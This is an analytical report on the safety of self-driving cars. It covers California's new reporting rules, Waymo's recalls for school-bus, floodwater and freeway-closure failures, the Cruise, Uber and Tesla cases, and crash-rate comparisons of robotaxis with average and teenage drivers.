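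The divider and the sign were ordinary objects, and more training data about them would not have helped. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. California withdrew the company's permit and later allowed it to resume testing only with a safety driver. This condition was sensible because test drivers in the first year's reports took control an average of 0.83 seconds after an alert.

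A disengagement report would have correctly recorded this as a failure of the technology. But anyone who used the total number of disengagements to measure how well cars handle new situations would have wrongly counted it as evidence about unfamiliar hazards. The total can also leave out real failures to handle unfamiliar hazards. For example, a policy that does not recognise floodwater may drive into it without detecting any failure, and if no human intervenes, no disengagement is recorded.

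### What replaced the reports

Companies had disliked the reports for years. According to The Robot Report, most called disengagement figures misleading, including Waymo and General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, although Cruise publicised its improving rate. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry no longer considered disengagements a meaningful measure of safety and preferred to compare crash rates with those of human drivers. The state agreed to drop the disengagement reports. The companies had an obvious interest in this outcome, but there were real problems with the figures.

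The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must now file:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a human must be ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
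| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also report crashes under every type of permit.

The new rule defines a reportable system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably and leads a human to take over. Companies must choose from a list of causes that includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users, which should make their reports easier to compare. But if a policy confidently plans to drive into floodwater and the test driver stops it, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule clearly covered that takeover because it was necessary for safety. The new rule may therefore miss some of the best evidence about unfamiliar hazards.

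A vehicle counts as immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. A car that resumes driving after advice from a remote assistant does not appear to count, so some of the robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco blackout might not have counted.

The braking reports could give some evidence of how well cars anticipate hazards. They cover braking that is harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). Companies must state what kind of object the car braked for, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. If a test fleet often braked hard for pedestrians at short range, its cars might be driving too fast towards places where their view is blocked.

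But the state requires these reports only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Companies had argued that hard braking is often the right response and that reporting all of it would mislead the public. The state chose to focus on faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. Most streets where children step out from between parked cars have lower limits. The Santa Monica crash would have been exempt because the limit there was 25 mph, and also because the robotaxi was a deployed vehicle.

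Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The state does not appear to have published any of them by early December.

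## Recalls and crashes in unfamiliar situations

Recall filings describe failures in more detail than disengagement reports did. When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to tell NHTSA what goes wrong, how it found out and how it will fix the problem. For a driving system, the fix is usually new software, which the company can send to its cars remotely. Waymo decided on three such recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, for failures around school buses, floodwater and freeway roadworks. The filings give only the company's account, and Waymo left the box for the cause empty in all three, but they contain enough detail to work out roughly whether a car failed to detect something, misjudged it or acted wrongly.

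### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off and the bus folds away its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that other Waymos had done the same.

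In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. The cars already had a feature that stops them blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. Earlier releases had the same feature but, according to Waymo, did not cause this behaviour.

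The cars had detected the buses and had slowed or stopped for them. The software then misjudged the situation, and a rule about priority turned that misjudgement into a bad action. The scene was ordinary, since school buses are common on American streets. But the rule began to receive predictions unlike those it had handled before, which resembles a distribution shift inside the software.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a hotfix, a quick change outside the normal release schedule. It reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions.

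### School-bus incidents after the fix

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) quotes the district's complaint that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring it that updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have received the updates until 17 November, which makes those five violations weaker evidence that the fix failed.

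An incident on 12 January 2026 is harder to explain that way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went past while it waited for a reply. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed.

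This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car stopped correctly and asked for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo describes remote help as advice that a vehicle may reject, but this car acted on it. A stricter rule that kept a car stopped whenever it might be facing an active school bus would have prevented the violation, though it would also cause some needless waiting. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

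In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, and that the agency will look for the causes of those later incidents.

This does not show that the fix made no difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly twelve more passed between the end of the update and the query. If incidents had continued at a constant monthly rate throughout, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. If the true share were 60%, the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters:

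(0.60 / 12) ÷ (0.40 / 2) = 0.25.

School holidays and a growing fleet complicate this calculation, and NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The fix did not end the violations, and the public figures are too limited to show how much it reduced them.

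### Floodwater on a fast road

The flood recall is the clearest case of an unfamiliar hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles across both generations of the driving system then in use.

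This car's system also detected signs of danger but responded too weakly, so a better detector of strange scenes would not have been enough.

Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that its cars were better at stopping for water on slower streets. Stopping in a fast lane is also risky, because the driver behind may not react in time. The planner may have given this risk too much weight and slowed down without stopping, or the training data may have included very few examples of cars stopping for water at that speed. The filing does not show which explanation is correct.

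On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, and the permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May. The interim measure depends on someone predicting the flood, so a car could still encounter deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

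### Closed freeway lanes

The third recall concerned roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The cars had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

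On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo said the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The measures introduced after Phoenix had evidently not prepared the cars for a closure that looked different. Novices show a similar weakness when hazard training improves their performance in the situations it covered but not in others.

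Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is a useful precaution because it gives the car more time even if it recognises the zone late. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

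The remedy did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a new filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but it may be the same event as the three incidents the filing lists for 9 November. At about the same time, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

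California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's DMV told KQED that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective action (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, which Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes as temporary. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in these events and was still working on a remedy.

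On the same day, Waymo filed a recall for a fault involving a blocked view. A car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the car no longer followed the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

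### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 and caused traffic jams. School Bus Fleet reports that the company briefly suspended service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. So many cars asked at once that some had to wait for an answer. The fleet still got through more than 7,000 dark signals.

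Most of the cars could therefore handle a dark signal. They got into difficulty because they met thousands of them in one evening, and their requests for a remote check, sensible in themselves, formed a queue. Remote assistance works best when cars need help at different times, but a blackout, flood or earthquake affects them all at once. According to the California State Assembly, the stranded cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Waymo has since made an update, which only another large power cut would properly test.

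### Cruise and Uber

The most serious failure by a driverless robotaxi in California happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise said in a recall that November that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, but it made the result worse here because the car had failed to keep track of the person, who was underneath it. A rule to stay still after any contact with a person would have helped only if the software had detected the contact.

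Cruise updated its cars to stay stopped after such a collision. The update never had a fair test because Cruise lost its driverless permits in California and never regained them, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service. California withdrew the permits amid claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash to the state by pausing the video before the dragging.

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test vehicle happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was also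 not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while their own system was driving. The safety driver was watching her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. A person walking a bicycle across a road is somewhat unusual, but the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop even if its software never settled on a classification. Uber later removed the braking delay.

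### Tesla in fog and glare

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to two named parts of its software. That may not be possible with a system closer to a single learned policy. The main public test of such a system is the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility, which covers the supervised product and its beta version but not Tesla's robotaxis.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million. By then NHTSA was examining nine incidents, including one involving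 a death and two involving injuries, and checking whether six more were related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

Tesla stopped using radar, so FSD relies on cameras alone. Its "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA is concerned that sun glare, fog or airborne dust may impair the cameras without triggering a warning in time for the driver to react. Tesla has updated this system, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

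These crashes began with a failure to detect a hazard, or to recognise that detection had failed. A fleet of millions of cars must have recorded plenty of fog and glare. More data could teach a policy to slow down when the image is washed out, but not to detect a car that the image does not show. Fog is therefore more like the parked van than the flooded road. The right response is to choose a speed that allows for whatever may be out of sight, which many human drivers also fail to do.

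NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). As of early December, the agency does not appear to have closed the case or obtained a recall. The nine incidents show that FSD can crash in poor visibility, but until the agency publishes its findings, it is unclear how often this happens or whether attentive drivers would have done better.

### Limits of learning or faulty priorities?

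Some of these failures came mainly from decisions engineers wrote into the software. Others look more like a learned system failing to generalize from its training to a new scene.

| Case | Step that failed | Most likely source | Has the fix held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Judging, then acting | Changed predictions combined with an older priority rule | Violations continued, at an unknown rate |
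| Floodwater | Judging or acting | Unclear: a faulty priority or too few examples | Interim restriction, with a permanent fix still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway closures | Detecting, and probably judging | Poor generalisation and faulty priorities | No |
| Blackout | Acting | Too many requests to remote staff at once | Untested on the same scale |
| Cruise | Detecting and judging | Misread collision, then a rule to pull over | Untested in driverless service |
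| Uber | Judging and acting | Assumptions about pedestrians and a braking delay | Uber sold the division |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Detecting | Limited sensors and late or missing warnings | Tesla's update might have prevented three of nine crashes |

What happens after a correction can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. Fixing a faulty rule should stop the failure it caused, whereas a system that generalises poorly will tend to fail again when the scene changes a little. By this standard, the freeway closures are the best evidence of a limit of learning. The cars missed ramp signs in April, drove between cones in May and were still entering closed lanes in the autumn, after two rounds of correction. Research policies showed a similar weakness at Fail2Drive's altered construction sites.

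The test is not decisive, because a badly written rule can also keep failing in new ways. The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. A priority in a hand-written planner is a line of code that someone can read and change, but in a learned planner it depends on the examples and rewards used in training. When Waymo writes that its system wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, it may be describing something the system learned, so calling it a priority may make it sound too easy to correct.

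Several of the worst outcomes did not require an unfamiliar scene. The school-bus fault arose in ordinary traffic, and Uber's software had several seconds to respond to a pedestrian in the road. More training examples might have helped, but they would not have removed the braking delay or determined which rule should take priority. Counting every recall as a case of distribution shift would overstate how much of the problem lies in the data.

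### One update for every car

On 12 January in Austin, a Waymo and several human drivers passed the same school bus within a short time. The human drivers would have needed correcting one by one, but Waymo could send one correction to more than 3,000 cars within two weeks.

An update can spread a fault in the same way. Waymo's cars had not shown the school-bus behaviour before the August release, but any car in the fleet could show it afterwards. The release was in wide use for about seven weeks, from mid-September until the hotfix began to arrive on 5 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in that time, although only a tiny fraction of those miles involved a stopped school bus.

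Shared software also makes failures more likely to come in groups. Suppose 3,000 novices learn separately, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the law on school buses. The number who get it wrong will usually be close to 30. Now suppose 3,000 cars run the same software, and each new release has a 1% chance of containing the same error. The average is still 30 faulty cars per release, but about 99 releases in 100 produce none and the other produces 3,000. A crash rate measured during the good releases would not reveal the risk of a bad one.

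The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the freeway recall, when five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven made it in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers also follow one another into closed lanes, but a closure that confuses one Waymo is likely to confuse the next, because both run the same software. The fleet may also have an advantage, because a person or program that quickly notices the first car's error could close the road to the others.

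Companies can limit the damage from a new fault by releasing software in stages. Waymo installed its hotfix over 12 days, so a new fault in the first few cars might have been noticed before it reached the others. But a slow release also leaves the old fault on the road for longer, and it helps only with faults that occur often enough for a small group of cars to encounter them. A fault that occurs once in five million miles would probably go unnoticed until most of the fleet had the software.

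### Changing the software or restricting where it drives

Waymo was much quicker to restrict where its cars drove than to update their software. It restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the incident, and restricted freeways the day after the Bay Area entries. The first car received updated software four weeks after the freeway restriction in May, and the last car received the school-bus hotfix eight weeks after the first known school-bus event.

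A restriction is quick to impose because no one has to understand the fault first, but it doesn't make the software better at handling the hazard. A car that no longer uses freeways will not enter a closed freeway lane, but it may still misread cones on a city street. Like a teenager banned from driving at night, it also stops gaining experience of the conditions it avoids, although the company can still practise in simulation or with test drivers.

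A software update can improve the car's behaviour itself, but it does not necessarily involve retraining. The school-bus remedy sounds like a change to the order of two rules, which engineers could have made without training a network on new examples. Better recognition of construction zones probably required retraining. Waymo's filings do not distinguish rule changes from retraining, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a fix should work in scenes unlike the ones that prompted it.

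Restrictions also inconvenience passengers, so companies may resist them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off hours until it had made deeper changes to its software. In an email of 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept driving during those hours. It maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. The bus that a Waymo car passed on 12 January was picking up students at 7:55 in the morning, so a pause would have prevented that incident.

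Until April 2026, California's rules gave the DMV few options between leaving a company alone and taking away its permit. After Cruise cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. The new rules allow narrower limits, such as Waymo's freeway ban. Unlike a teenager's licence restrictions, which expire, the ban will remain until Waymo shows the state that its corrections work.

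## Crash rates of robotaxis, average drivers and novices

Crash rates over millions of miles allow a rough comparison of robotaxis, average drivers and seventeen-year-olds, whereas recall filings describe individual failures.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated data page, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault. Quartz reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes for the 220 million miles to March.

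Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used the same kind of matching over 56.7 million miles.

Waymo then adjusts the benchmark to match where in each city its cars drive. Suppose a city centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 3. For a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving there, the benchmark should be 5.

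The human benchmark is the number of vehicles involved in crashes per mile driven. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the human total, so both cars must be in the crash count. With a robotaxi fleet, usually only one of the vehicles in a crash belongs to the fleet. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the fleet's rate with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

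Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while federal rules require robotaxi companies to report even minor injuries. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' safety advantage slightly.

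### How certain is the 95%?

The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, a 94.8% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The rates by city suggest that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

reduction = 1 − observed / expected = 1 − 3 / 58 ≈ 95%

The count of three crashes could easily have been one or six by chance. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by 58 gives about 1% and 15%, which correspond to reductions of 99% and 85%.

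That range does not account for any error in the figure of 58. It also depends on Waymo having found every serious case. The company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. Two missing cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Crashes are also not fully independent when every car runs the same software.

The injury figure is much less sensitive to chance because it is based on about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. The same method gives a range of 79% to 85% for the reduction. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

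### The IIHS analysis

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the "maybe" cases as reportable.

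Of the 736 eligible crashes from 2021 to 2024, 159 passed this test, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo reports.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes and is very weak evidence.

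San Francisco probably looks worse because of the human drivers in the comparison. The table compares Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes with the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. The middle column excludes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes because Teoh and colleagues made no such correction.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the correction | IIHS |
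|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two methods agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area there, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars then drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's benchmark matches that driving more closely, since denser areas generally have more crashes per mile. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's overall benchmark, so the overall reduction depends heavily on the adjustment for that city. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71%.

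### Empty cars, rear-end crashes and company data

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the driverless Waymos in their reportable crashes were empty, and Jang (2026) estimated the effect of empty cars on injury rates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Among driverless crashes serious enough to involve a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the robotaxi was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers.

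If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, the reduction would fall from 82% to roughly 72%. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times. Waymo has two good answers. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and it reports that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is occupied. Empty cars that injure nobody also benefit the public, provided that empty trips don't add too much traffic.

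Waymo's cars have 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark. Critics also point to how often other drivers run into the back of robotaxis, which might mean that the cars brake unpredictably. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark, because other types have fallen even more.

Nearly all of that improvement seems to come from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle in front. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, the Waymo was the car in front in about 79. In the human benchmark of 169 crashes, the human driver would be in front in half, or about 85. Other drivers therefore seem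 to run into Waymos about as often as they run into anyone else. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower, but they had only 13 crashes, and their interval includes no difference.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, but this explains little of its advantage in bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison that Waymo worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

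That partnership is typical of the evidence. Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation, and even the IIHS analysis depends on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. Those descriptions may favour the company. Jang had a language model read them to identify which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. However, federal law requires the crash reports, and Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat its calculations. Hiding an injury crash would also be risky because the other people involved can report it.

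Quartz also cites analysts who point out that Waymo drives only on roads it has already mapped in detail. The benchmark partly accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but the result applies only to those areas. It also doesn't cover other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates because the companies don't publish their driverless miles.

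None of these objections alone comes close to erasing Waymo's advantage. Waymo would still have about a third fewer injury crashes than the average driver even if the comparison dropped the correction for unreported crashes, used the IIHS rate for San Francisco and adjusted for empty cars. Making all three changes together would be harsher than the evidence warrants.

### Where novices fall on the scale

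The average driver in these comparisons has usually been driving for many years. Weast reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have more than four times as many crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, and about three times as many fatal crashes. These figures are based on a 2022 travel survey.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) has older but more detailed figures, from 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 14.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 7.3 at ages 18 and 19, about 3.2 at ages 30 to 59, and 2.4 at ages 60 to 69, the lowest rate. The average across all ages works out at about 3.7. The youngest drivers' rate was therefore about 3.8 times the average for all crashes and, by the same calculation, 3.4 times the average for injury crashes.

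Let k be a group's crash rate divided by the average driver's, and r be Waymo's rate divided by the average driver's. Then

group's rate ÷ Waymo's rate = k / r.

Waymo's data show an injury crash rate 0.18 times that of average drivers (r = 0.18). The IIHS analysis gives a ratio of 0.32 for police-reportable crashes (r = 0.32). If 16- and 17-year-olds crash 3.4 times as often per mile as average drivers (k = 3.4), they would have about 19 injury crashes for every one that a Waymo had over the same distance.

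| Drivers | k (injury / all crashes) | Injury crashes for each one by Waymo | Police-reportable crashes for each one by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60–69 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1 / 1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Aged 18–19 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 11 | 6.2 |
| Aged 16–17 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 19 | 12 |
| Aged 16–17, first month alone | 5.2 / 5.7 | 29 | 18 |

*Calculated from the AAA Foundation, Waymo and IIHS figures. The last row is an illustration.*

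The last row is a guess, because good figures per mile by months of experience are hard to find. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that teenagers are 50% more likely to crash in their first month with a licence than after a full year. The figure in the row is therefore the average for 16- and 17-year-olds multiplied by 1.5, assuming that average describes someone with about a year's experience. A smaller increase is also plausible, because in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* the monthly crash rate over the first two months was only 20% to 35% above the first-year average, depending on the age at licensing. Both sources count crashes per driver, so if teenagers drive less in their first weeks, the increase per mile would be larger.

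In *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers*, Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues (2020) used cameras and sensors in people's own cars to measure miles driven. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 4.0 times the crash rate of those aged 35 to 55 (confidence interval 2.3 to 7.0). The youngest group's rate fell from 1.38 crashes per 10,000 miles in the first three months of the study to 0.89 in months 10 to 12, but the fall was not statistically significant. Many of these teenagers were already past their first months of driving alone when the study began.

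That study shows how much the definition of a crash matters. It counted any physical contact, as well as running off the road without damage, and found about 95 crashes per million miles among the youngest drivers. The AAA Foundation's police-reported rate for the same ages is 14.3. Comparing the rate of 95 directly with Waymo's injury crashes would greatly exaggerate novices' relative risk. Using k avoids most of this problem because it compares young and average drivers under one definition before bringing in Waymo.

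Other differences remain. The AAA Foundation's figures cover the whole country, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's cover city streets. k would be higher in San Francisco than nationally if novices struggle most in dense traffic, but it could be lower if their worst crashes involve speed on rural bends. Teenagers also drive at different hours. Weast notes that they often have older or smaller cars, which protect people less, so some of their excess injuries come from the vehicle.

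These problems make each entry in the table unreliable, but they would have to be enormous to reverse the order. Even with all three of the sceptic's adjustments, 16- and 17-year-olds would have about five times Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

### Tesla's disputed figures

Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that the company had compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed against all crashes in the United States, including minor ones.

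Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about 1.06 crashes in which their own airbags deployed per million miles, while the IIHS analysis found 4.06 police-reported crashes of all kinds over the same distance. By these figures, Tesla's method would make an exactly average driver appear almost four times as safe as average.

Reuters also objected that Tesla compared its cars with an American fleet that is much older on average and has fewer modern safety features. The supervising driver can stop the system's mistakes from causing crashes, so even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together. Two US senators have asked NHTSA whether it has checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them.

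The public figures are not enough to tell whether Tesla's system is safer or less safe than ordinary driving, and they are even less useful for judging Tesla's driverless robotaxis.

### Crash types and driving conditions

Rates by type of crash say more about hazards than the overall figure does. These are the injury crashes that Waymo reports, beside the number it would expect from human drivers:

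| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |

Robotaxis had few single-vehicle crashes, whereas many fatal teenage crashes involve only the teenager's car, usually after a loss of control at high speed. Junctions provide another contrast. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Trained teenagers still made many errors on such turns in the simulator study described earlier. However, Jang's figure covers turns by either vehicle, not just the robotaxi.

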